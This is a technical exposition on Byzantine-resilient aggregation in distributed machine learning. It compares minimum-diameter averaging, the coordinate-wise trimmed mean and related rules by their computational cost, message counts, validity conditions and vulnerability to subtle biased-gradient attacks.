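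The dimension of the vectors doesn't affect the search, because the node computes each distance only once. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the total computation as $\binom{n}{f} + n^2 d$, up to constant factors. With one Byzantine node there are only $n$ groups, so the search takes very little computation.

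The search also takes negligible time in small systems. *Garfield* (2020), which describes a software library for Byzantine-resilient training, reports that the time for MDA on a graphics processor grew only quadratically with the number of vectors when $f$ was set to about a quarter of $n$. With 15 vectors and $f = 3$, for example, testing the 455 groups takes little work compared with computing the 105 distances over all the coordinates.

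CWTM can sort the values in each coordinate. Sorting 100 values takes roughly 700 comparisons, so a million coordinates take about 700 million. A selection algorithm avoids the full sort by finding the $f$-th smallest and $f$-th largest values in time proportional to $n$. The total time is then of order $nd$, the same as for a plain average, and doesn't depend on $f$. Several processors can also process different coordinates in parallel. In *Garfield*'s timings, the coordinate-wise median, which needs similar work, took about as long as plain averaging, around 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 vectors.

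Operation counts predict running times only roughly. A server can compute all the distances from inner products, using

$$\|x - y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot y ,$$

which turns most of the work into one matrix multiplication, an operation that graphics processors do very fast. (Rounding errors can spoil the result when two long vectors are nearly equal.) Both rules are linear in $d$, so doubling the size of the model doubles the work per vector. Without a server, every node has to do this work in every round.

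### An exact search that skips most groups

It is possible to find the most compact group without testing all of them:

1. Compute and sort all the pairwise distances.
2. Pick one of them as a trial diameter $D$, and mark every pair of vectors that are farther apart than $D$. A group of diameter at most $D$ exists if dropping $f$ vectors can break up all the marked pairs.
3. Take any marked pair. At least one of its two vectors has to go, so try dropping each in turn, and continue in the same way with the remaining vectors. Abandon a branch if a marked pair is left after $f$ drops.
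4. If some branch succeeds, try a smaller $D$. Otherwise try a larger one, halving the list of candidates each time.

Step 3 has at most $2^f$ branches. For $n = 100$ and $f = 16$, that is at most 65,536 branches per trial, and 13 trials are enough for 4,950 distances. The total is fewer than a million branches, compared with $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ groups. The result is a group of the smallest possible diameter, so all of MDA's guarantees still hold.

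Step 3 is the vertex cover problem, which can be solved with fewer branches. If a vector belongs to three or more marked pairs, the node can either drop that vector or keep it and drop all its partners, which removes at least three vectors at once. Once no vector belongs to more than two marked pairs, the pairs form chains and rings, which are easy to solve directly. The number of branches then grows roughly as $1.47^f$. On a trusted server with 100 nodes and $f = 49$, that is about a hundred million branches per trial in the worst case, compared with $6 \times 10^{14}$ for the simpler version.

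The amount of computation still grows exponentially with $f$. The problem is NP-hard for vectors of unrestricted dimension, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Systems with hundreds of Byzantine nodes may have to use a rule that needs less computation.

### Filtering by distance to one's own vector

In the December 2020 version of their paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose closest-vectors averaging, a shortcut for nodes that trust their own data. Each node drops the $f$ received vectors farthest from its own and averages the rest. This takes on the order of $dq$ operations, because a node only computes distances from its own vector. With 100 nodes and $f = 14$, it computes 85 distances instead of 3,655.

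In return, the shortcut needs $n \ge 7f + 1$ nodes instead of $6f + 1$. At least $q - f$ of the vectors at a node, including its own, are honest and therefore within $\Delta$ of its own. The $q - f$ vectors closest to its own are then also within $\Delta$, even if some are Byzantine. But the vectors of two honest nodes can be $\Delta$ apart, so the Byzantine vectors they keep can differ by up to $3\Delta$, compared with $2\Delta$ for MDA. With $q = h$, this raises the factor by which the diameter shrinks per round from $4f/(n-2f)$ to $5f/(n-2f)$, which is below 1 only for $n > 7f$.

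This is a small loss for most systems. For example, a network of 100 nodes can tolerate 14 Byzantine nodes instead of 16. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the averaging constant also approaches that of MDA, about $3f/h$, when $f$ is small compared with $q$.

*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* uses the same filter, under the name nearest-neighbour averaging, with momentum and a broadcast that prevents conflicting messages. Each round takes on the order of $n(d + \log n)$ operations per node. One round per training iteration is enough if $n \ge 11f$. When $n = 11f$, the proof guarantees only that a round removes about 1% of the variance between honest nodes, which is still enough to keep the models from drifting apart. The method needs on the order of $\log n$ rounds per iteration to tolerate any $f$ below $n/5$.

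*Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) timed a filter in which nodes compare the vectors they receive only with their own. In a partly connected network of 30 nodes training on CIFAR-10, aggregation took an eighth as long as with a decentralised version of Krum and a thirtieth as long as with Bulyan. Both Krum and Bulyan compare all the vectors with one another.

### Clustering around a received vector

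A trusted server usually has no vector of its own to filter by. Yi and colleagues solve this by trying every received vector as a possible centre. They start from two clustering problems. In *1-centre clustering with outliers*, the task is to find the smallest ball that covers $n - f$ of the vectors. In *1-mean clustering with outliers*, it is to find the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n - f$ nearest vectors. Both problems are NP-hard if the centre can be anywhere, so the server uses an approximation:

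1. For each received vector, find the $n - f$ vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. Compute the cost of this group, which is the largest distance from the centre for the 1-centre rule and the sum of squared distances for the 1-mean rule.
3. Return the average of the group with the lowest cost.

This takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations for any $f$, and the cost it finds is at most twice the true minimum. On the five vectors from the earlier example of MDA, where $(0,-3)$ is Byzantine and $f = 1$, the groups are:

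| Centre | Vector left out | Largest distance | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(3,4)$ | 3.00 | 20 |
| $(3,0)$ | $(0,-3)$ | 4.00 | 30 |
| $(3,4)$ | $(0,-3)$ | 5.00 | 54 |
| $(1,1)$ | $(0,-3)$ | 3.61 | 20 |
| $(0,-3)$ | $(3,4)$ | 4.24 | 44 |

The 1-centre rule chooses the group around $(0,0)$. It drops an honest vector and returns $(1,-0.5)$, as MDA does. For the 1-mean rule, the groups around $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ tie, and only the second excludes the Byzantine vector.

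Yi and colleagues prove that the 1-centre rule has a resilience coefficient of at most $(2\sqrt{2}+1)f/(n-f)$, or about $3.83f/h$, while MDA's is at most $2f/h$. A simpler argument lowers the 1-centre bound to $3f/h$. All honest vectors are within $\Delta$ of each other, so the chosen group has radius at most $\Delta$ and diameter at most $2\Delta$. The pairing argument for MDA then applies, except that a surviving Byzantine vector can be up to $3\Delta$ from a dropped honest one instead of $2\Delta$. The 1-centre rule therefore avoids the exponential search, and its worst-case error is at most 1.5 times MDA's bound.

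For the 1-mean rule, Yi and colleagues bound the error in terms of variance, with

$$\kappa = \frac{6f\,(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2} .$$

With 101 nodes and one Byzantine node, this is 0.061 for CWTM, about six times the lowest possible value. CWTM also takes less computation. Yi and colleagues object that CWTM discards $2f$ values in every coordinate, wasting information, which may slow training even if its worst case is better.

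There are faster approximation algorithms for the 1-centre problem. One from 2018 takes time on the order of $nd$, and one from 2008 stores only about $f$ vectors at a time. Both find a ball within a constant factor of the best one, though the factor may be larger than 2.

The guarantees for the two rules assume a trusted server. Without one, the Byzantine vectors in two nodes' groups can be up to $4\Delta$ apart, and the argument used for MDA then shows that the diameter shrinks only if $n > 8f$. In that setting, filtering by a node's own vector takes less computation and tolerates a larger fraction of Byzantine nodes.

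### Counting messages

With a trusted server, 100 nodes need 200 messages per round, one to the server and one back for each node. In a plain exchange without a server, every node sends its vector to the 99 others, for a total of 9,900 messages. MDA and closest-vectors averaging need no additional messages.

The CWTM protocol adds reliable broadcast and witnesses. If all 100 nodes take part and report each accepted vector separately, one round takes:

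| Step | Messages | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Every node sends its vector | 9,900 | full vector |
| Every node forwards every vector | 990,000 | full vector |
| Every node confirms every vector | 990,000 | short fingerprint |
| Every node reports what it has accepted | 990,000 | name of the sender |

The total is about 3 million, on the order of $n^3$. Confirmations can carry a cryptographic fingerprint instead of the vector, because an honest node confirms a vector only after other honest nodes have forwarded it in full to every node.

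Forwarding uses by far the most bandwidth. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, a node sends about 0.4 gigabytes in a plain round, which takes 0.3 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second. With reliable broadcast, it sends about 40 gigabytes, which takes 32 seconds.

A better broadcast protocol wouldn't change the order of growth. *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* cites the result that deterministic reliable broadcast needs on the order of $n^2$ messages when a constant fraction of the nodes may be Byzantine, so broadcasts by all $n$ nodes need on the order of $n^3$. The paper's own protocol replaces reliable broadcast with a weaker form of agreement and needs only about $n^2$ messages per round for any $f < n/3$. It takes roughly $6\log_2(M/\varepsilon + 1)$ rounds, where $M$ is the largest honest input in absolute value and $\varepsilon$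 is the permitted disagreement. If $M$ is a thousand times $\varepsilon$, that is about 60 rounds.

However, this protocol handles single numbers and guarantees only that the output lies between the smallest and largest honest inputs. If 99 honest nodes start at 0 and one starts at 1, all 100 may end at 1. Applying the protocol to each coordinate would therefore lose the accuracy that CWTM gets from averaging.

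Signatures can also save messages. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* uses signed echo broadcast, in which a sender collects signed receipts for its vector and then sends them to everybody as proof. With 100 nodes, this takes about 30,000 messages per round. Signed echo broadcast prevents honest nodes from accepting different vectors from the same sender, but one honest node may accept a vector that another never accepts, so the witness mechanism can't rely on it.

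The total number of messages also depends on the number of rounds. In the 1,000th iteration of the learning algorithm by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the nodes have to halve the diameter of their gradients ten times. With 100 nodes and $f = 1$, both rules need three rounds, so CWTM takes 300 times as many messages in total. With $f = 16$, MDA is close to its limit and each round removes only about 6% of the disagreement, so it needs 115 rounds and 1.1 million messages, while CWTM needs seven rounds and 21 million. CWTM sends about six times as many messages as MDA if we count only those that carry full vectors.

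### Measured slowdowns

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the throughput of both methods on ten nodes with $f = 1$, for three ResNet models and some smaller networks. They compared it with plain averaging among the same nodes. For the ResNet models, the results were:

- The MDA-based method was at most 1.7 times slower when all nodes had identically distributed data. With heterogeneous data, its slowdown was almost three times as large.
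- The CWTM-based method was slower by slightly more than a factor of ten. Its slowdown with heterogeneous data was twice that with identically distributed data.

Heterogeneous data adds overhead because the nodes have to agree on their gradients as well as their parameters. The smaller networks slowed down much more than the ResNet models, presumably because their gradients are so quick to compute that communication takes up most of the running time.

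With ten nodes, a round of the CWTM protocol takes 31 times as many messages as a plain exchange, so the measured slowdown is smaller than you would expect from the message count alone. El-Mhamdi and colleagues hadn't optimised their code, and a better implementation might reduce the slowdown further. But the runs are weak evidence of how much computation MDA needs in larger systems, because a node that waits for nine vectors and drops one has only nine groups to test, and the search took practically no time.

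*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2023) compared the number of gradients that each node computes. In its experiments with 16 nodes on CIFAR-10, the 2021 algorithm needed 2,001,000 gradients per node, while the method with momentum and nearest-neighbour averaging needed 100,000. The difference comes from the growing batches in the 2021 algorithm. If the batch grows by one example in each of 2,000 iterations, the total is 2,001,000, while a constant batch of 50 gives 100,000. Replacing the aggregation rule would therefore not avoid the extra gradients, but using momentum to reduce the noise does.

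### Thresholds, accuracy and cost side by side

The table gives the computation per node per round and the total number of messages per round, both up to constant factors. "Search" means finding the most compact group, which takes $\binom{n}{f}$ tests if a trusted server does it directly. The constant is the resilience coefficient with a server and the averaging constant without one. For CWTM, the constant is the bound derived from the variance, which applies in any dimension.

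| Rule | Nodes needed | Constant | Constant for $n = 100$, $f = 1$ | Computation | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted server, synchronous** | | | | | |
| MDA | $2f+1$ | $2f/h$ | 0.020 | $n^2d$ + search | $n$ |
| 1-centre clustering | $2f+1$ | $3f/h$ | 0.030 | $n^2d$ | $n$ |
| CWTM | $2f+1$ | $\sqrt{f/(2(h-f))}$ | 0.071 | $nd$ | $n$ |
| **No server, asynchronous** | | | | | |
| MDA | $6f+1$ | about $3f/h$ for small $f$ | 0.032 | $n^2d$ + search | $n^2$ |
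| Closest-vectors averaging | $7f+1$ | about $3f/h$ for small $f$ | about 0.03 | $nd$ | $n^2$ |
| CWTM with reliable broadcast and witnesses | $3f+1$ | $\sqrt{f/(h-2f)}$ | 0.10 | $nd$ | $n^3$ |

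## Other standards for an acceptable output: hull, box and ball

In averaging agreement, the quality of an output depends only on its distance from the honest average. Much of the literature on distributed agreement instead uses a *validity condition*, which requires the output to lie in a region around the honest vectors, such as their convex hull or the smallest box or ball that contains them. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean (CWTM) fail some of these conditions, but whether a rule satisfies a validity condition does not determine how close its output is to the honest average.

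The five vectors from the earlier examples show how the regions differ. The honest vectors are $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(3,4)$ and $(1,1)$, the Byzantine node sends $(0,-3)$, and $f = 1$. The hull of the honest vectors is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$. The box runs from 0 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 4 in the second. The ball has centre $(1.5, 2)$ and radius 2.5. CWTM returns $(1.33, 0.33)$, which lies in all three regions. MDA returns $(1, -0.5)$, which lies outside all three but misses the ball by only 0.05.

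### The convex hull

Two 2013 papers, one by Mendes and Herlihy and one by Vaidya and Garg, introduced *multidimensional approximate agreement*. It requires the honest nodes' outputs to be within some $\varepsilon$ of one another and to lie in the convex hull of the honest starting vectors. The hull condition is useful when all honest vectors satisfy a linear constraint, such as entries that sum to 1, because every point of the hull then satisfies it too.

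A node can't identify the honest vectors, so it needs a point in the hull of every group that could be the honest one. The intersection of these hulls is the *safe area*. With too few nodes, no suitable point exists. Suppose four nodes in an asynchronous network hold vectors in the plane, and one node may be Byzantine. Three nodes hold the corners A, B and C of a triangle, and the fourth is silent.

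- The node at A has to consider that B may be lying, while the fourth node is honest but slow and also holds A. The hull is then the segment from A to C, so the output must lie on it.
- C may be the liar instead, so the output must also lie on the segment from A to B.
- Only A lies on both segments, so this node can't move. The same reasoning keeps the other two nodes at B and C, and the three never agree.

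In $d$ dimensions, the same argument works with $d+1$ corners and one silent node. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* gives the general requirement as $n > \max(3, d+2)f$ on an asynchronous network and $n > \max(3, d+1)f$ on a synchronous one. With one Byzantine node and a million parameters, an asynchronous network would need 1,000,003 nodes. For a large model, no rule can guarantee an output in the hull, so the fact that MDA and CWTM don't is no reason to prefer another rule.

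The hull condition can also make the output less accurate. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (Cambus and Melnyk, 2023) gives a construction that looks like this in the plane. Three honest nodes send $(0,0)$, $(1, 0.01)$ and $(1,-0.01)$, and a Byzantine node sends a second $(0,0)$. The honest hull would be the segment from the origin to $(1, 0.01)$ if $(1,-0.01)$ were Byzantine, and the segment from the origin to $(1,-0.01)$ if $(1, 0.01)$ were. These segments meet only at the origin, so a server that must guarantee an output in the hull has to return $(0,0)$. The honest average is $(0.67, 0)$, so the error is two thirds of the honest diameter. CWTM returns $(0.5, 0)$, with an error of 0.17.

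### An agreement algorithm based on enclosing balls

*Faster Convergence*, from September 2026, presents an algorithm called BallMidpoint. Despite its name, it guarantees an output in the convex hull and uses balls only to choose a point there. On an asynchronous network, each round works as follows:

1. The nodes exchange their vectors with a protocol called Gather. They reliably broadcast their vectors, then exchange the sets they have accepted, and then exchange the unions of those sets. All honest nodes end up with at least $n - f$ vectors in common. (The witness mechanism described earlier guarantees this only for each pair of nodes.)
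2. Each node considers every way of dropping $f$ of its accepted vectors, computes the convex hull of the rest, and intersects these hulls to get its safe area.
3. It finds the smallest ball that encloses the safe area and adopts the centre of this ball as its new vector.

The radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors shrinks by a factor of at least $\sqrt2$ in every round. To see why, let $P$ be this radius and put the ball's centre at the origin. Because of the common vectors, all the safe areas share some point $p$. If node $i$'s safe area has an enclosing ball with centre $m_i$ and radius $\rho_i$, then

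$$\|m_i - p\|^2 \le \rho_i^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|m_i\|^2 + \rho_i^2 \le P^2 .$$

The second inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem, since the safe area lies inside the honest ball. Adding the two inequalities gives $\|m_i - p\|^2 + \|m_i\|^2 \le P^2$, so every $m_i$ lies within $P/\sqrt2$ of $p/2$.

An adversary can hold the algorithm to this rate. Suppose $f$ is at least 4, $f$ honest nodes are at each corner of a square, and any other honest nodes are at its centre. Four Byzantine nodes broadcast vectors very far away to the left, right, top and bottom. The adversary makes the nodes at each corner accept one of these vectors, a different one for each corner. The four groups then move almost to the midpoints of the sides. These midpoints form a smaller square, turned by 45 degrees, on which the adversary can repeat the attack.

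Shrinking the ball by a factor of about 1,000 takes 20 rounds. At the best rate previously known for this problem, a factor of 0.935 per round, it takes 104. The improvement matters for problems with few dimensions, such as getting robots to gather in one place. The threshold of $(d+2)f$ rules the method out for training, and computing the ball's centre exactly can take time that grows exponentially with $d$.

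El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that collaborative learning is equivalent to averaging agreement, which does not require outputs to lie in the hull. The introduction to *Faster Convergence* instead describes collaborative learning as equivalent to approximate agreement. A protocol that always ends at one corner of the hull would satisfy the 2013 definition, but its output could be almost a diameter away from the average.

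### The box

*Box validity* requires every coordinate of the output to lie between the smallest and largest honest values in that coordinate. This is the range property of trimming, so CWTM satisfies it on a trusted server when $n > 2f$, and on an asynchronous network with reliable broadcast and witnesses when $n > 3f$. The required number of nodes doesn't depend on the dimension.

The box can be much larger than the hull. If four honest nodes send $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, the hull is a diagonal segment, but the box is the square from $(0,0)$ to $(3,3)$. If a Byzantine node sends $(100,-100)$, CWTM returns $(2,1)$, which is in the square but off the diagonal. The safe area for the same five vectors is the segment from $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$, and its midpoint is the average of the honest vectors.

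*Faster Convergence* objects that coordinate-wise agreement depends on a fixed coordinate system, as CWTM does. If we rotate the example so that the honest vectors lie along the horizontal axis, their second coordinates are all 0, so one liar can no longer move the output off the line. Averaging agreement does not depend on the choice of axes, and the averaging constant for CWTM already covers the worst possible orientation.

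MDA doesn't satisfy box validity. In an example from Cambus and Melnyk, most honest nodes are at $(0,0)$, $f$ of them are at $(1,0)$, and the Byzantine nodes send $(0, 0.999)$. With five nodes and $f = 1$, MDA drops $(1,0)$ because that leaves a slightly smaller diameter, and returns $(0, 0.25)$. All the honest vectors have a second coordinate of 0, so this output is outside the box. Its distance from the honest average is 0.35, within MDA's limit of $2f/h = 0.5$.

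### The ball

The hull and box of two honest vectors at $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both the segment between them. An output of $(0.01, 0.5)$ violates both conditions, although it would do no harm in training. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes the smallest ball around the honest vectors as the permitted region. In this example, the ball is a disc of radius 0.5, which contains $(0.01, 0.5)$.

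The ball always contains the hull but not always the box. For honest vectors at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, the ball has radius 1, while the corners of the box are 1.41 from the centre. In $d$ dimensions, a point in the box can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ radii from the centre.

Guaranteeing an output in the ball still takes about $(d+1)f$ nodes. An example of the difficulty in the plane uses three equal discs that touch one another, with two vectors at each of the three points of contact and one on the far side of each disc. Each disc then has five of the nine vectors on it, and with $f = 4$ any of these groups of five could be the honest one. Each disc is the smallest one containing its group, and no point lies in all three. The best choice is the middle of the gap between the discs, 1.155 radii from each centre.

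The 2026 paper therefore relaxes the condition and allows the output to be up to $c$ radii from the centre. When $n > 2f$, the best possible rule has a factor $c$ below $\sqrt2$ in any dimension. It has to compute the smallest ball around every group of $n - f$ vectors, so its cost grows much like that of MDA's direct search. For MDA, Cambus and colleagues prove

$$c = 1 + \frac{2f}{n-f} .$$

The proof resembles the earlier bound on MDA's error. Any Byzantine vector that is kept lies at most three radii from the centre, the kept honest vectors lie within one radius, and at most $f$ of the $n - f$ kept vectors are Byzantine. For the geometric median, the paper gives $c = 2(n-f)/(n-2f)$. With 101 nodes and one Byzantine node, the factors are 1.02 for MDA and 2.02 for the geometric median. With 50 Byzantine nodes, they are 2.96 and 102, so the geometric median's factor is "at most constant"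 only if the Byzantine share stays clearly below one half.

The paper doesn't analyse CWTM. Box validity alone would give it a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or 1,000 for a million parameters, but the variance bound for a trusted server gives a much better one. Let $r$ be the radius of the honest ball, $m$ the distance from its centre to the honest average, and $s$ the root-mean-square distance of the honest vectors from their average. Then $m^2 + s^2 \le r^2$, because no honest vector is more than $r$ from the centre. CWTM is within $\sqrt\kappa\, s$ of the average, with $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, so its distance from the centre is at most

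$$m + \sqrt{\kappa}\,s \ \le\ \sqrt{1+\kappa}\;r \ =\ \sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\;r .$$

With one Byzantine node among 101, the factor is 1.005 in any dimension. With 33 Byzantine nodes, it is 1.39, compared with a bound of 1.97 for MDA.

These factors don't measure accuracy as averaging agreement defines it. If 99 honest nodes are at $(-1,0)$ and one is at $(1,0)$, the honest average is $(-0.98, 0)$. The ball has radius 1 and contains $(1,0)$, so it permits an output 1.98 away from the average. MDA's guarantee limits the error here to 0.04.

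### Comparing the output with all candidate averages

Cambus and Melnyk's *centroid approximation* does measure the distance from the honest average, for which "centroid" is another name. But it compares this distance with a different quantity from the honest diameter:

1. Take every group of $n - f$ received vectors and compute its average. Any of these candidates could be the honest average.
2. Find the smallest ball that contains all the candidates, and let $R$ be its radius.
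3. Divide the output's distance from the honest average by $R$. The largest value that this ratio can take over all inputs is the rule's approximation ratio.

The centre of the ball has a ratio of at most 1, and no rule can guarantee less. On the five vectors from the start of this section, the candidates are the five averages that we computed for MDA, and $R$ is 0.95:

| Rule | Output | In hull and box? | Error | Error divided by $R$ |
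|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | $(1,\ -0.5)$ | no | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| CWTM | $(1.33,\ 0.33)$ | yes | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| BallMidpoint, one step | $(1.09,\ 0.45)$ | yes | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Centre of the candidates' ball | $(1.38,\ 0.38)$ | yes | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Box algorithm (described below) | $(1.38,\ 0.50)$ | yes | 0.84 | 0.88 |

$R$ depends on the Byzantine vectors, but the honest diameter doesn't. If the Byzantine node sends $(100,100)$ instead, the centre of the candidates' ball moves to $(14.25, 13.75)$. The error and $R$ both grow to 17.7, so the ratio is still 1. The output is optimal by this measure, even though the attacker can push it arbitrarily far away. MDA returns the exact honest average on the same input.

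A good ratio is therefore not enough by itself, and Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, combine it with validity conditions. With a trusted server, they find that stricter conditions force larger ratios:

| Condition | Lowest ratio that a rule can guarantee | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| If all $n$ nodes are honest and send the same vector, return it | 1 | centre of the candidates' ball |
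| If all honest nodes send the same vector, return it | 2 | MDA |
| Stay in the honest box | between about $\sqrt{\min\{(n-f)/f,\ d\}}$ and $2\sqrt{\min\{n,\ d\}}$ | CWTM, box algorithm |
| Stay in the honest hull | about $2d$, if $n > (d+1)f$ | point of the safe area nearest to the ball's centre |

MDA's output is one of the candidates, and so is the honest average when exactly $f$ nodes are Byzantine. Both then lie in a ball of diameter $2R$, which gives MDA its ratio of 2. Any rule with a finite averaging constant must satisfy the second condition in the table, and MDA has the best possible ratio under that condition.

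CWTM's larger ratio is mostly a result of guaranteeing box validity. In the earlier example with 100 honest nodes and 100 parameters, each honest node sends a 1 in its own coordinate and the Byzantine node sends the zero vector. Any rule that guarantees box validity must return zero, because in each coordinate the single 1 could have come from the Byzantine node. The error is 0.1 and $R$ is just under 0.01, so the ratio is about 10 for every such rule.

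When there is no server, the nodes apply their rule repeatedly. Cambus and Melnyk bound MDA's ratio by 4 for synchronous networks with reliable broadcast and $n > 4f$. They also give 3.8, but that calculation leaves out the first two terms of a geometric series. For asynchronous networks with $n > 7f$, their figure is 10.4. The ratio for CWTM is of the order of $2\sqrt d$ on synchronous networks and $4\sqrt d$ on asynchronous ones, both with $n > 3f$.

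### The box algorithm

Staying inside the honest box limits the ratio much less than the 2025 paper on centroids by Cambus and colleagues suggests. The paper states an upper bound of $(1 + \frac{f}{n-f})\,2\sqrt{d}$ for every rule with box validity, but its proof inverts a fraction. Suppose 101 nodes send single numbers, 51 zeros and 50 ones, with $f = 1$. The candidate averages are 0.49 and 0.50, so $R$ is 0.005. A rule that returns 1 stays in the box, but its error is at least 0.5, so its ratio is at least 100, while the stated bound is 2.02.

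The box algorithm of Cambus and Melnyk avoids such outputs by using a second box, the smallest one around the candidate averages. A node that has received $k$ vectors on a synchronous network does the following in each round:

1. In every coordinate, drop the $k - (n-f)$ smallest and largest values. The range of the remaining values gives the first box.
2. Average the $n - f$ smallest values and the $n - f$ largest values. These two averages are the ends of the second box in that coordinate.
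3. Return the midpoint of the overlap between the boxes.

The second coordinates of the five vectors are $-3$, 0, 0, 1 and 4. The first box runs from 0 to 1 and the second from $-0.5$ to 1.25, so they overlap from 0 to 1 and the node returns 0.5.

The boxes always overlap because the trimmed mean lies in both. The algorithm differs from CWTM mainly in taking a midpoint. This halves the longest edge of the honest box in each round, as the trimmed midpoint does.

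The first step must trim fewer values when fewer vectors arrive to keep the ratio finite. If the Byzantine nodes send nothing, only one candidate average remains and $R$ is 0, so any error makes the ratio infinite. A version of CWTM that always trims $f$ values at each end would return 0 for three honest values 0, 0 and 1, with $n = 4$ and $f = 1$. It would fail this standard, although its error, a third of the diameter, is the lowest that any rule can guarantee under averaging agreement.

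### When the target is the geometric median

In their 2025 paper on collaborative learning, Cambus and colleagues claim that existing methods offer no proof that the agreement step converges or produces good gradients. The paper judges an output by its distance from the geometric median of the honest vectors, and replaces the candidate averages with the geometric medians of all groups of $n - f$ vectors. Because this target differs from the one used for MDA and CWTM, the claim is not a criticism of those two methods.

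By that standard, Krum has no bounded ratio. Suppose three honest nodes send $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a fourth, Byzantine node sends nothing. The only candidate is the geometric median of these three vectors, about $(0.21, 0.21)$, so $R$ is 0. Krum must return one of the three vectors, so it misses the target. The plain average, $(0.33, 0.33)$, also misses it, even though it is the ideal output under averaging agreement. The paper also shows that safe-area methods have no bounded ratio for this target.

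The earlier convergence finding concerns nodes that take the geometric median of a minimum-diameter group, so it doesn't apply to MDA. On a trusted server, where convergence isn't an issue, taking the geometric median of such a group has a ratio of at most 2.

The paper adapts the box algorithm to get both convergence and a bounded ratio without a server. Each node intersects the trimmed box with the smallest box around the candidate geometric medians and moves to the midpoint of the overlap. On a synchronous network with reliable broadcast and $n > 3f$, the longest edge of the honest box halves in every round, and the ratio is at most $2\sqrt{d}$. Sorting the coordinates gives the box around the averages, but not the one around the geometric medians. As the paper defines the algorithm, a node must compute a geometric median for every group of $n - f$ vectors, and the number of groups grows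 as fast as in MDA's direct search.

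## Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean (CWTM) both limit what an attacker can gain by sending extreme vectors. But the attacker can send vectors that resemble honest ones and are all slightly wrong in the same direction. Neither rule can reliably remove them, and if the small error recurs in every round, it can stop training or even reverse it. The attacker can introduce a larger error when the honest vectors are farther apart, either because gradients are noisy or because the nodes have different data.

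### A wrong value that looks ordinary

Suppose a trusted server receives one value from each of nine nodes, two of which are Byzantine. The seven honest nodes send $-1$, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, whose average is 2. Both Byzantine nodes send $-1$, a value that an honest node also sent. The table compares the outputs with those for a crude attack, in which both send $-1000$:

| Rule | Both send $-1$ | Both send $-1000$ |
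|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.33 | $-220.67$ |
| CWTM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MDA | 0.43 | 2.00 |

MDA returns the exact honest average under the crude attack ($-1000$). Under the subtle one ($-1$), it keeps both false values and drops the honest 4 and 5, because that leaves the smallest diameter. CWTM drops 4 and 5 under both attacks, so its error is the same. The plain mean is useless under the crude attack but is the most accurate of the three under the subtle one.

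Yi and colleagues argue that no rule can avoid this trade-off. They give an example of 11 vectors, four of them Byzantine, that could result from either of two attacks. In a *sneak attack*, the Byzantine vectors lie among the honest ones, off to one side. In a *siege attack*, they lie around the outside. The 11 vectors are the same in both cases, and nothing labels the Byzantine ones, so a rule must return the same output for both. If this output is more accurate than the plain mean under one attack, it is less accurate under the other. Most rules guard against the siege attack because distant vectors can do unlimited damage to a mean, while the honest spread limits the damage from a sneak attack.

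### How a small bias adds up

In the example with nine nodes, the average gradient is 2 and CWTM returns 1, so training still moves in the right direction, at half speed. Suppose all the honest gradients fall by 1 as training proceeds, so that they run from $-2$ to 4 and average 1. If the Byzantine nodes send $-2$, CWTM returns 0 and training stops. With MDA, training would already have stopped at an average gradient of 1.57. If the gradient of the average loss is $0.1x$, training with CWTM stops at $x = 10$ instead of reaching the minimum at 0.

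With many parameters, the bias can be longer than the gradient. Suppose there are 25 nodes, five of them Byzantine, and a million parameters. The true gradient has length 1, and each honest node's estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every coordinate. Each honest vector is then about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.01 = 10$ away from the true gradient. In so many dimensions, the noise vectors of two honest nodes are almost perpendicular, so their estimates are about $10\sqrt{2} \approx 14.1$ apart.

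A false vector can therefore be almost 10 units from the true gradient, in the worst possible direction, and still be closer to each honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another. If all five Byzantine nodes send this vector, MDA keeps the five copies and drops five honest vectors. Its output is then off by about $\frac{5}{20} \times 10 = 2.5$, in addition to ordinary noise. Over 100 rounds in which the true gradient hardly changes, the parts of the output add up as follows:

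| Part of the output | Length in one round | Length of the sum over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1 | 100 |
| Sampling noise | about 2 | about 20 |
| Bias from the attack | 2.5 | 250 |

In a single round, the bias is barely larger than the noise. Over many rounds, the noise changes direction and mostly cancels, but the bias accumulates. If the bias points against the gradient, the parameters move uphill.

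CWTM does no better here. If the attacker spreads the shift evenly over the coordinates, each false value is only one standard deviation from the true value. With normally distributed noise, CWTM is then off by about 0.31 standard deviations in each coordinate, or 3.1 in total.

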